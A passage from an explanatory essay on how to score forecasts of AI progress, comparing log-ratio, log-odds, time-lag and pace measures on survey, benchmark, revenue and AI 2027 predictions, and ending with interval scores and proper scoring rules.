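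Noise in the estimated outcomes adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected squared log error, and so preserves their expected ranking, if the estimates are right on average on the log scale and their errors are unrelated to the forecasts. An estimate that is equally likely to be double or half the true value is right on average on the log scale but too high on average in FLOP, so the same result does not hold for squared error in FLOP. Even when both conditions hold, noise can change the expected ranking under absolute log error, so squared log error is the safer choice when the outcomes are rough estimates.

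A consistent bias does more damage than noise. The seven benchmark-based estimates were too high by a factor of 1.4 on average, so using them as outcomes would favor forecasters who guessed somewhat high. Seven comparisons are too few to establish a bias, but an evaluator can check whether one would matter by dividing the outcomes by 1.4 and scoring the forecasts again. If the ranking changes, the forecasts are too close to rank with this data.

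Organisers can settle part of this in advance by naming the source that will decide the outcome. For example, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on whether anyone will train a model with 10^27 FLOP resolves on developers' own statements or Epoch AI's estimates. This makes the question answerable, but forecasters are then predicting the published figure, which may differ from the true one. The largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, is a factor of two below the threshold, and benchmark-based estimates are typically off by at least that much.

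## Quantities with a ceiling: benchmark scores and adoption shares

Log-ratio error works badly for percentages that approach 100%. Suppose a forecaster predicts that an AI model will score 91% on a benchmark, and it scores 99%. The log-ratio error is only 0.08. But she predicted a 9% failure rate and the actual rate was 1%, so for anyone who has to deal with the failures, her forecast was wrong by a factor of nine.

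The log-odds error takes both views into account. The odds of a share p are p/(1 − p), so a score of 91% has odds of about 10 to 1 and a score of 99% has odds of 99 to 1. The log-odds error of a forecast f for an outcome y is the difference between the logarithms of their odds:

ln(f / (1 − f)) − ln(y / (1 − y)) = ln(f / y) − ln((1 − f) / (1 − y))

The right-hand side is the log-ratio error of the score minus the log-ratio error of the failure rate. In the example it is −0.08 − 2.20 = −2.28. Counting failures instead of successes reverses the sign of the log-odds error but leaves its size unchanged. For small shares the failure term is close to zero, so the log-odds and log-ratio errors are nearly equal. For example, the AI Digest survey's forecast for public concern was 2% and the outcome was 0.625%, which gives a log-odds error of 1.18 and a log-ratio error of 1.16.

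Three simpler measures start from the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The percentage-point error is that gap. Dividing it by the outcome gives the APE of the score, and dividing it by 100% minus the outcome gives the failure-rate error. The table shows all four measures for the survey's benchmark questions.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Points | APE of score | Failure-rate error | Log-odds error |
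|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20 | 24% | 111% | 1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 17% | 46% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9% | 37% | 0.55 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 2% | 1% | 0.03 |

The Cybench forecast is the worst on every measure. The OSWorld forecast's error is nearly twice the SWE-bench forecast's in percentage points, but the two are about equal in log-odds because a point changes the log-odds more near the ceiling. One point changes the log-odds by about 0.04 at a score of 50% and by about 0.11 at 90%.

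Percentage-point and log-odds errors can also rank two forecasts for the same benchmark differently. A respondent who expected SWE-bench Verified scores to stay at o3's 71.7% would have missed by 9.2 points, compared with 7.1 for the median forecast. But in log-odds, the no-progress forecast has the smaller error, 0.51 against 0.55.

The best forecast depends on the measure here too. Suppose a forecaster thinks scores of 20%, 50% and 80% are equally likely. Her best answer is 20% under the APE of the score and 80% under the failure-rate error, because each measure favors low guesses of the quantity it divides by. Under absolute error in points or log-odds, it is the median, 50%.

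### When equal steps in log-odds make sense

Log-odds error suits a quantity that follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, because its odds then grow by a constant factor each year. The error measures how far the forecaster misjudged that growth, as log-ratio error does for training compute.

Cybench's starting score of 35% corresponds to odds of 0.54. The median forecast implied that the odds would triple, but they rose 8.5-fold. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. So, at least for respondents who extrapolated from the score they saw, the log-odds error of 1.03 consists of 0.42 from the outdated starting score and 0.61 from underestimating growth.

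Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a more general reason to use log-odds. They fitted one model to 1,324 scores, from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The log-odds of the score are therefore α × (C − D). If the forecast and the outcome are for the same benchmark, D cancels, and the log-odds error is α times the error in capability. They estimate that the capability of the best models has risen by about 0.55 units a year, so log-odds on any one benchmark should rise roughly linearly.

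There is some evidence that log-odds is a good scale for benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of them, and predicted the hidden scores from the rest. They compared seven ways of transforming the scores before making predictions. The best method that could predict every missing score used log-odds and had a median error of 4.6 points. A probit transform, which uses the bell curve instead of the logistic curve, did equally well, and ranking the models within each benchmark was almost as good.

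The choice between the logistic curve and the bell curve affects close comparisons. The OSWorld forecast is about 16% worse than the SWE-bench forecast on the probit scale and 4% worse in log-odds. Neither gap is large enough to show which forecast was better.

### Faulty questions and ceilings below 100%

The log-odds formula assumes that a score of 100% is possible. If some questions have wrong answers or unfair tests, scores may level off below that. For a known ceiling c, an evaluator can replace p/(1 − p) with p/(c − p). This matters a lot for SWE-bench Verified, where Epoch AI puts the error rate at 5% to 10% and found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it ran.

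| Assumed ceiling | Log-odds error of the 88% forecast (outcome 80.9%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 1.60 |
| 87% | undefined, because the forecast is above the ceiling |

If the ceiling is 90%, this was the worst of the four benchmark forecasts, much worse than the one for Cybench. The error is 7.1 points in every row.

Later work suggests that the fair ceiling was lower still. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems, out of 500, that o3 had failed to solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems), often tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%.

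But 84% isn't a hard limit either. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on knowledge of the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem statements, which suggests that these were in their training data.

The successor benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, shows even more clearly that subtracting the faulty tasks doesn't give the ceiling. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, which would put the ceiling near 70%, yet the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some faults make tasks easier, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass.

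Estimating the ceiling from past scores is also unreliable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the best scores over time. The curves level off at 94% for MMLU (general knowledge), 92% for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and 104% for HumanEval (programming), which is above the maximum possible score of 100%.

Published error rates for benchmarks also need careful reading. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the share of invalid questions as 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU and 42% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the axis of its chart is labeled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious ones. The rate across a whole benchmark could be far lower.

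Some tests also have a floor above zero. Ho and colleagues note that random guessing scores 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, so a rise from 26% to 30% may represent more progress than the change in odds suggests.

An organiser who wants to score forecasts in log-odds should fix the ceiling and floor before the outcome is known. Otherwise the evaluator's choice of ceiling could decide the ranking. When nobody knows the ceiling, scoring in percentage points is safer for forecasts near the top of the scale.

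### Small tests and extreme scores

Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so a perfect score gives every forecast below 100% an infinite error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos avoid this by moving scores of 0% and 100% slightly inwards, but the error then depends on how far they are moved. If the outcome is 100%, a forecast of 90% has an error of 2.4 if the evaluator moves the outcome to 99%, and 4.7 if she moves it to 99.9%.

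Adding half a task to both the number solved and the number failed makes the adjustment less arbitrary. The same forecast then has an error of 2.2 on a 40-task benchmark and 4.7 on a 500-task one. The larger error is reasonable because a perfect score on 500 tasks is stronger evidence that the model rarely fails.

Even below 100%, a single task can have a large effect on the log-odds of a small benchmark's score. Cybench has 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points. Solving a 21st task raises the log-odds by 0.10, and solving a 39th raises them by 0.72.

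If the tasks are a random sample of a larger set of similar tasks, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of tasks. For the final scores this is 0.41 on Cybench and 0.11 on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. The Cybench forecast is about 2.5 standard errors from the outcome, and the SWE-bench forecast is almost five. Cybench still has the larger error in log-odds, but it is less certain how much of that error reflects the models' ability rather than the choice of tasks.

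OSWorld's starting score of 24.5% and final score of 72.6% come from different tests. Epoch AI reports that the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and that about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web data.

### Whether benchmark points have a natural scale

One point on a benchmark is 1% of its tasks, but the designers decide which tasks to include. If they had added 40 trivial tasks to the 40 in Cybench, or 40 impossible ones, the gap in points between any two models would be half as large.

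| Version of Cybench | Forecast | Outcome | Points | APE of score | Failure-rate error | Log-odds error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 82% | 20 | 24% | 111% | 1.03 |
| With 40 trivial tasks | 81% | 91% | 10 | 11% | 111% | 0.86 |
| With 40 impossible tasks | 31% | 41% | 10 | 24% | 17% | 0.44 |

The forecaster expected the models to solve the same original tasks in every row, but her error in points halves when the designers add either impossible or trivial tasks. Adding impossible tasks doesn't change the APE of the score, and adding trivial tasks doesn't change the APE of the failure rate. The log-odds error changes in both cases.

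Log-odds errors on different benchmarks are not directly comparable. In Ho and colleagues' model, a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, so a small gain in capability changes its log-odds a lot. A log-odds error of 0.55 corresponds to 0.28 units of capability if the slope is 2, and to 0.14 units if it is 4. Dividing by the slope puts the errors on one scale, but only if a single capability number describes each AI model well. Ho and colleagues found exceptions, including Anthropic's Claude models, which did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted.

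A simpler option is to divide the miss in points by the actual gain over the period. The ratio is the same for all three versions of Cybench, because the extra tasks shrink the miss and the gain by the same factor. The results are 43% for Cybench, 27% for SWE-bench Verified, 26% for OSWorld and 2% for FrontierMath. But the ratio depends on the starting score. Measured from o3's 71.7%, the SWE-bench Verified miss is 77% of the gain rather than 27%.

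A second SWE-bench forecast shows the same weakness. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, predicted that the score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the best actual score was 74.5%. The miss is 10.5 points, or 0.66 in log-odds, slightly worse than the survey's forecast on both measures. But it is more than four times the actual gain, because the score rose only 2.5 points.

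### Scores without a ceiling at 100%

RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, so the usual log-odds formula fails. The forecast of 1.1 would have odds of 1.1/(−0.1), a negative number, which has no logarithm. The maximum score is uncertain. Binksmith and colleagues estimate around 2.0 with no time limit, and Epoch AI estimates 1.82. The forecast's log-odds error is 0.06 with a ceiling of 2.0 and 0.07 with a ceiling of 1.82, while its log-ratio error is 0.03. The log ratio is the better default because it doesn't require an estimate of the maximum, although it still depends on RE-Bench's arbitrary zero.

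The case for ratios is stronger for time horizons, which are the lengths of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Here zero has a clear meaning and there is no fixed maximum. Ho and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in line with capability:

ln(time horizon) = 3.69 × C − 4.58

A log-ratio error in the time horizon is therefore proportional to the error in capability, and so is a log-odds error on a single benchmark. Forecasting half the actual time horizon underestimates capability by about 0.19 units.

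Time horizons may not grow exponentially forever. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reports that an S-curve fits the data better, though its model has more parameters than the exponential. Even if the horizons level off, nobody knows at what length, so an evaluator would have no ceiling to put into the log-odds formula.

### Adoption shares and user counts

A forecast stated as a count of users can still be close to a ceiling. Suppose a country has 50 million workers, and a forecaster predicts that 45.5 million of them will use AI. If 49.5 million do, her count is only 8% too low. But her forecast share was 91% and the actual share was 99%, so she expected nine times as many non-users as there were. Her forecast would be good enough for an AI company estimating its sales, but not for a government planning courses for people who don't use AI. A service with a few hundred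 million users worldwide is still far from the ceiling, so the log ratio of the counts works well.

The European Union publishes AI adoption shares that can be used to test a forecast. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2024* (2024) reported that the share of EU businesses using AI had risen only from 7.6% in 2021 to 8% in 2023, and warned that at the current rate it might stay below 17% in 2030. *EU companies lagging behind in digital transformation* (2024), from the Italian news agency ANSA, reported this upper limit as a point forecast of 17%. That forecast was generous, since a straight line through the 2021 and 2023 shares reaches only 9.4% in 2030.

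The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 20.0% in 2025. The forecast was for 2030, so scoring it now requires an estimate of what it implied for 2025. Steady growth from 8% in 2023 to 17% in 2030 passes through about 10% in 2025. Against an outcome of 20%, the error is 10 points, with an APE of 50% and a log-odds error of 0.81. The log-ratio error is similar, at 0.69, because both shares are far from the ceiling. If the same forecast is restated as the share of businesses not using AI, it is 90% against an outcome of 80%, an APE of only 12.5%.

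The same European Commission report shows how much the choice of measure matters when shares are at different stages. It lists changes in several digital indicators between 2021 and 2025 as percentages of their 2021 values. The table shows the scores of a hypothetical forecaster who predicted in 2021 that nothing would change.

| Indicator | 2021 | 2025 | Points | APE of share | APE of remainder | Log-odds error |
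|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic 5G coverage | 65.8% | 96.8% | 31.0 | 32% | 969% | 2.76 |
| Fibre to the premises | 49.7% | 74.1% | 24.4 | 33% | 94% | 1.06 |
| Businesses using AI | 7.7% | 20.0% | 12.3 | 62% | 15% | 1.10 |

The AI forecast is the worst by APE, and the 5G and fibre forecasts are almost tied. But the share without 5G fell from about a third to 3.2%, while the share without fibre only halved. Log-odds error reflects that difference. It also puts the fibre and AI forecasts close together, because the odds of each nearly tripled.

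Extrapolating a share's growth rate can also give an impossible forecast. The share of EU businesses using AI rose by 48% between 2024 and 2025, and five more years at that rate would take it to 142% in 2030. The odds that a business used AI rose by a factor of 1.6, and five more years of that growth would give 72%. Adoption may not follow a logistic curve, but a forecast made from the odds can never exceed 100%. The share in 2025 had already passed the 17% once expected as an upper limit for 2030.

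## Error measured in time

A quantity that keeps growing eventually passes any value a forecaster names. An evaluator can therefore ask when it passed that value, instead of how far off the value was on the forecast date. If the quantity grows at a continuous rate g per year, the answer is the log-ratio error divided by g:

time lag = ln(forecast / outcome) / g

A negative lag means the quantity reached the forecast value before the forecast date, so progress was faster than the forecaster expected. A positive lag means the quantity had not yet reached the forecast value by that date.

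The AI Digest survey's revenue forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion, a log-ratio error of −0.64. Revenue grew by a factor of 4.75 over the year, so g is ln(4.75), or 1.56, and the lag is −0.64/1.56, or −0.41 years. If growth was steady, the three companies passed $16 billion in early August, five months before the end of the year.

The same proportional miss can mean very different lags. The table takes growth rates for compute and chips from Epoch AI (2026), and time horizon figures from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's earlier estimate that time horizons double every 7 months, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shortens that to 3.6 months.

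| Quantity | Growth per year | Lag for a factor-of-two miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Time horizons (METR's earlier estimate) | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Combined AI revenue in 2025 | 4.75× | 5.3 months |
| Training compute | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Time horizons (METR, November 2026) | 10× | 3.6 months |

A factor-of-two miss now equals about three months of progress on time horizons but most of two years on chip performance per dollar. Measuring error in time also makes very wide forecasts easier to grasp. The hypothetical forecaster of the largest training run has a 90% interval from M/10 to 10M. At 5× a year, a factor of ten is 17 months of growth, so she is unsure of the timing by about a year and a half either way.

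### Choosing the growth rate

Dividing by the actual growth rate gives the time at which the actual value reached the forecast. An evaluator could equally calculate when the forecaster's own curve would have reached the outcome. The survey's median forecast implied growth of 3.4× from the $4.7 billion that respondents saw. At that rate, revenue would have reached $30.4 billion a little over six months after the end of 2025. So the forecast was off by five months using the actual growth rate, or by six using the forecast rate.

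The difference is larger when growth changes speed. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about sevenfold in the first seven months of 2026, then 25% in the next three. A factor-of-two miss equals a lag of two and a half months at the first rate and more than nine months at the second. OpenAI's revenue hardly changed in October and November 2026. The lag is infinite at zero growth, so OpenAI's reported 20% shortfall against internal expectations can't be sensibly expressed in months.

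Estimates of the growth rate also change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened its estimates of the doubling time for METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland), partly because the trend was faster on a new version of METR's task set. A forecast that was off by a factor of two would have had its lag cut by a month or more, with no new information about the forecast itself.

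### The pace multiplier

The pace multiplier is the actual progress since a starting date divided by the progress forecast for the same period. A pace of 1 means the forecast was right, 2 means reality moved twice as fast, and 0.5 means it moved half as fast. For a quantity that grows by multiplication, it makes sense to measure progress in logarithms:

pace = ln(outcome / starting value) / ln(forecast / starting value)

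For the survey's revenue question, starting from $4.7 billion, this is 1.87 / 1.22, or about 1.5.

The AI Futures Project has used this measure to check its own scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The scenario, published on 3 April 2025, gives numbers for benchmarks, revenue, compute and other quantities up to the arrival of superhuman AI, which it places in 2027. In February 2026 the project compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened and concluded that progress on the quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

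Individual results varied widely. The scenario forecast that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%. It rose 2.5 points, which is 0.19 times the forecast pace, or 0.16 times when measured in log-odds.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, whereas the scenario's leading company was worth that much in June. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, scenario co-author Eli Lifland put the valuation's pace at 44% and the average for revenue and valuation at 80%. If that is a plain average, revenue alone scored about 116%.

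The project gives coding time horizons two scores for the same measurements. It gets 1.04 when it compares METR's results with a central trajectory from its April 2025 model, chosen from those that matched the scenario's timing, and 0.66 when it uses the curve it originally published, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 had only the published curve. In August 2025, tdko noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks at an 80% success rate, while the graph showed four hours by the end of the year. tdko took this as strong evidence against the model. The 0.66 score is a fairer grade of what the project told its readers, but 1.04 is more relevant for judging whether the underlying model was sound.

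There are two ways to compute pace against a curved forecast, and they can give different results. Suppose a scenario has a quantity doubling in the first year and growing eightfold in the second, but the quantity actually grows fourfold over the two years. Measured by progress, the pace is ln(4) / ln(16), or 0.5. Measured by time, the pace is 0.67, because the quantity took two years to reach the level it reached in the scenario after one year and four months. The two measures agree only when the forecast is a steady exponential, so they can differ for *AI 2027*, which forecast that progress would speed up.

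### Averaging the paces

The 65% headline figure depends on how the project combined the scores. Grouping the predictions into categories and averaging the categories in different ways gave between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual scores have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the predictions concern compute, where growth was mostly on pace. The project prefers categories because it sees compute as less central to tracking AI progress than other areas.

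This matters because the project uses the pace to adjust its dates. It stretches the time from the scenario's start to an event by 1/pace. For an event at the start of 2027:

adjusted date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace

| Pace | Source of the figure | Adjusted date |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average over categories | Early April 2028 |
| 65% | Headline | Early December 2027 |
| 75% | Mean of the 15 predictions | Early August 2027 |
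| 84% | Median of the 15 predictions | Early May 2027 |

The choice of average moves the date by eleven months, although the data are the same in every row.

Arithmetic averages of paces are questionable because a pace has no upper limit but cannot fall below zero unless the quantity shrinks. Paces of 2 and 0.5 are equal and opposite errors, but their arithmetic mean is 1.25, while their geometric mean is 1. For revenue and valuation, the geometric mean is 71%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 80%.

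In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that real progress was roughly 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario's, depending on the metrics and the averaging method. They used 75% to adjust their dates, which implies mid-2027 for the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

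The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that progress sped up by that much, because the AI Futures Project had changed its list of predictions. It dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which raised the figure by removing the very low SWE-bench score. It also dropped the late-2025 compute predictions, and that probably lowered the figure.

Some of the scores had really changed, though. Lifland wrote in the Second Thoughts comments that valuation, which had scored 44% a few months earlier, was now about on trend. Valuations jump when a company raises money, so their measured pace depends heavily on the month someone checks.

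There was also a dispute about which quantities belong in the average. The scenario's largest error was on public concern about AI. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one of the project's members conceded that it might have been better to leave this quantity out, since public attention doesn't change how fast AI capabilities advance. Leaving it out would have raised the pace and made the adjusted dates earlier. The member's argument is a good reason to exclude public concern from a score used to adjust dates, but not from a grade of the whole scenario, which also described how the public would react.

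### The starting value

A pace compares two gains, so it depends on where both gains start. In the survey's revenue question, the pace is 1.5 if both gains start at the $4.7 billion that respondents saw, and 1.7 if they start at the corrected $6.4 billion. The correction makes the forecast look worse because it removes the same amount from both gains, which increases their ratio. But most respondents never saw $6.4 billion. If the evaluator instead compares the growth they forecast from their own starting value, 3.4×, with the true growth of 4.75×, the pace is only 1.3. The time lag is less sensitive to the starting value, at 4.9 months with the corrected value and 4.1 months with the outdated one.

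The pace is more sensitive to the starting score when the forecast gain is small. tdko put the best SWE-bench Verified score at the time of the scenario's release at about 64%, not 72%. The forecast and the outcome don't change, but starting from 64% makes the actual gain 10.5 of the 21 points forecast, which raises the pace from 0.19 to 0.5.

A starting value can even change years later if it was an estimate. The scenario estimated how much faster AI companies improve their software because they use AI, which nobody can observe directly. By early 2026 the project thought its estimate for April 2025 had been too high, and that the speed-up had reached about that level only at the end of 2025. The resulting pace was 17%.

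Second Thoughts read this as a sign that the most important part of the forecast had failed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, replied that the slope was similar to what the project expected, but the whole line had shifted down. In an invented example, a scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.3 to 1.5 in a year, and researchers later decide that it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The pace is 1 when measured from the revised start, because the speed-up gained the 0.2 that the scenario forecast, but 0 when measured from the original start, because the speed-up has only reached 1.3.

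Kokotajlo is right that the 17% figure doesn't describe the speed of change. It does reflect a real error, since the scenario had AI helping its own development earlier than it actually did. Reporting the time lag separately from the growth rate would have shown both the speed and the error in timing.

By November, reality had gone from behind *AI 2027* to ahead of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data from Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR estimated the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Nineteen months after publication, the world was where the scenario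 would have been after 24, so its pace measured in time was about 1.3 times the scenario's.

This covers overall progress and not only software, so it isn't quite the quantity that scored 17%. It is also uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, it is a large change for nine months, and it shows that a pace multiplier is a poor guide to the future when the quantity can accelerate.

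### What these measures reward

If everyone agrees on the starting value, the lag and the pace can both be rewritten as percentage errors in the growth rate. Let q be the growth rate the forecaster expects and r the actual one. After t years the lag is t × (q − r) / r, which is the length of the forecast times the growth-rate error divided by the actual rate. The pace is r / q, so its distance from 1 is the growth-rate error divided by the forecast rate. These two ratios are the percentage error and relative error from earlier sections, and they have the same biases.

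Suppose a forecaster thinks a quantity is equally likely to grow 2×, 4× or 16× over the next year.

| Forecast growth | Average lag | Average distance of pace from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 months | 1.33 |
| 4× (median) | 6 months | 0.50 |
| 16× | 16 months | 0.42 |

She should forecast 2× if the organiser scores her on the lag and 16× if he scores her on the pace. A small change to either score would make the median the best forecast. For the lag, he can divide by a growth rate fixed in advance, which makes the lag proportional to the log-ratio error. For the pace, he can score the absolute value of its logarithm.

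### Predicted dates

A forecaster can predict when something will happen instead of predicting a value for a given date. The error is then already in months, without using a growth rate to convert it. *Checking in on AI-2027* measured error this way in the autumn of 2025. It found that everything the scenario had timed for August had essentially happened by the end of September, and concluded that progress was about one month behind the scenario.

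A one-month delay sounds much better than a pace of 65%, partly because the post checked different, mostly qualitative predictions and partly because little time had passed when it did. Counting from early April, taking six months instead of five is a pace of 0.83. If the delay stays at one month, the scenario's events for January 2027 happen in February, but if the pace stays at 0.83, they happen about four months late. A single early check can't distinguish a constant delay from a constant slower pace.

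Comparing forecast dates also requires choosing a scale. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's date was 26 months later than Kokotajlo's, or 2.7 times as far away. When a reader of the August update compared their forecasts by ratio, Lifland objected that one day and ten days differ tenfold but call for nearly the same actions. He didn't accept the plain difference either, because a year's disagreement matters more when the event is close, and he suggested that the right measure lies somewhere between the two.

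Evaluators can measure the error in a predicted date only once the event has happened, which could take decades. Lifland's distribution gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. If evaluators score only the events that have already happened, they leave out cases in which a forecaster was far too early, and people who expect rapid progress will look better than they should. A fair comparison also has to count overdue events. For example, *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score at the end of that year was 80.9%, so the forecast was already at least six months early, and the benchmark's faulty questions meant that nobody could be sure how much longer 85% would take.

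Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their medians were somewhat later. When beliefs about a date have a long tail into the future, the most likely date comes before the median. A forecaster who publishes the most likely date should therefore expect the event to happen later than forecast more often than not, and a pace somewhat below 1 is not evidence that her beliefs were wrong.

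### Pass or fail at a deadline

The simplest way to grade a dated prediction is to check at the deadline whether it came true. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

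A pass-or-fail grade is easy to check, but it hides the size of the error, because a prediction that comes true late gets the same grade as one that never comes true. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It marked the prediction as a miss and now says that this has since happened. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. That was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls.

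The State of AI Report defends strict deadlines, arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Deadlines do stop forecasters from claiming credit for anything that eventually happens. But measuring the lag also prevents this, since a prediction that comes true three years late gets an error of three years.

Pass/fail grading can also favour the worse of two forecasts. Suppose one person had predicted that combined AI revenue would reach $40 billion by the end of 2025, and another had predicted $10 billion. The outcome of $30.4 billion makes the first forecast a miss and the second a hit. At that year's growth rate, revenue would have reached $40 billion about two months after the deadline, while it had passed $10 billion nearly nine months before it. Forecasters can therefore raise their success rate by choosing modest thresholds and distant deadlines. The State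 of AI Report notes that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative.

Success rates from different graders are hard to compare. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI and had settled five by September 2026, with one hit and four misses. The gap between its 20% success rate and the State of AI Report's 48% may reflect which predictions each one collects more than who forecasts better. Neither rate accounts for forecasters' confidence, so a failed long shot counts the same as a failed near-certainty.

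## Scoring ranges and full probability distributions

Like success rates, the metrics for point forecasts ignore confidence. Suppose the hypothetical forecaster of the largest training run has a colleague with the same median, M, but a 90% interval of M/2 to 2M instead of M/10 to 10M. If both report only M, every point metric gives them the same score, whatever the outcome. Yet someone planning electricity supply would treat their forecasts very differently, because the first forecaster sees a one-in-eight chance that the run will exceed 5M, while her colleague puts it at about one in 15,000.

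A range shows this difference. It adds little when a forecast is accurate to within a few per cent, but when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude, the width of the range can matter more than its middle.

### How often the survey's ranges contained the outcome

About a third of the respondents to the AI Digest survey gave valid 80% intervals as well as point forecasts. Epoch AI counted how many of these intervals contained the outcome.

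| Question | Valid intervals | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Combined revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Across all seven questions, about 77% of intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% that respondents claimed. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks, because the survey had only seven outcomes. The 111 revenue intervals were all scored against the same outcome, so they amount to something nearer one test than 111. The revenue result does show that many respondents were overconfident about the quantity that grew fastest.

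Coverage is also a poor way to rank individuals. A forecaster could reach exactly 80% coverage by answering "between zero and a quadrillion" on four questions out of five and giving a range sure to miss on the other. A useful score has to penalise wide ranges as well as misses.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if a forecaster who reports her true beliefs can't expect a better score by reporting anything else, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes the goal of probabilistic forecasting as making distributions as narrow as possible while keeping them consistent with the outcomes.

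Some sensible-looking rules fail this test. Gneiting and Raftery discuss one that seems to penalize both inaccuracy and vagueness, because it adds the squared error of the forecaster's mean to the variance she states. But stating a larger variance always increases her penalty, so her best strategy is to report her mean with no uncertainty at all.

Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most recent literature treats them as penalties, so lower is better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The scores below are also penalties, except for one training game that awards points.

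### The interval score

The interval score needs only the two ends of a range. For an 80% interval from L to U, it is

interval score = (U − L) + 10 × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end, if the outcome is outside)

The multiplier is 2/α, where α is the probability the forecaster leaves outside the interval, here 0.2. This makes the score proper. If she raises U by one dollar, the interval becomes a dollar wider, which adds one point to her score (lower is better). Whenever the outcome is above U, the miss also shrinks by a dollar, which removes ten points. Raising U therefore lowers her expected score as long as she thinks the chance of an outcome above it is more than 10%, so she should stop at her 90th percentile. The same argument puts L at her 10th percentile.

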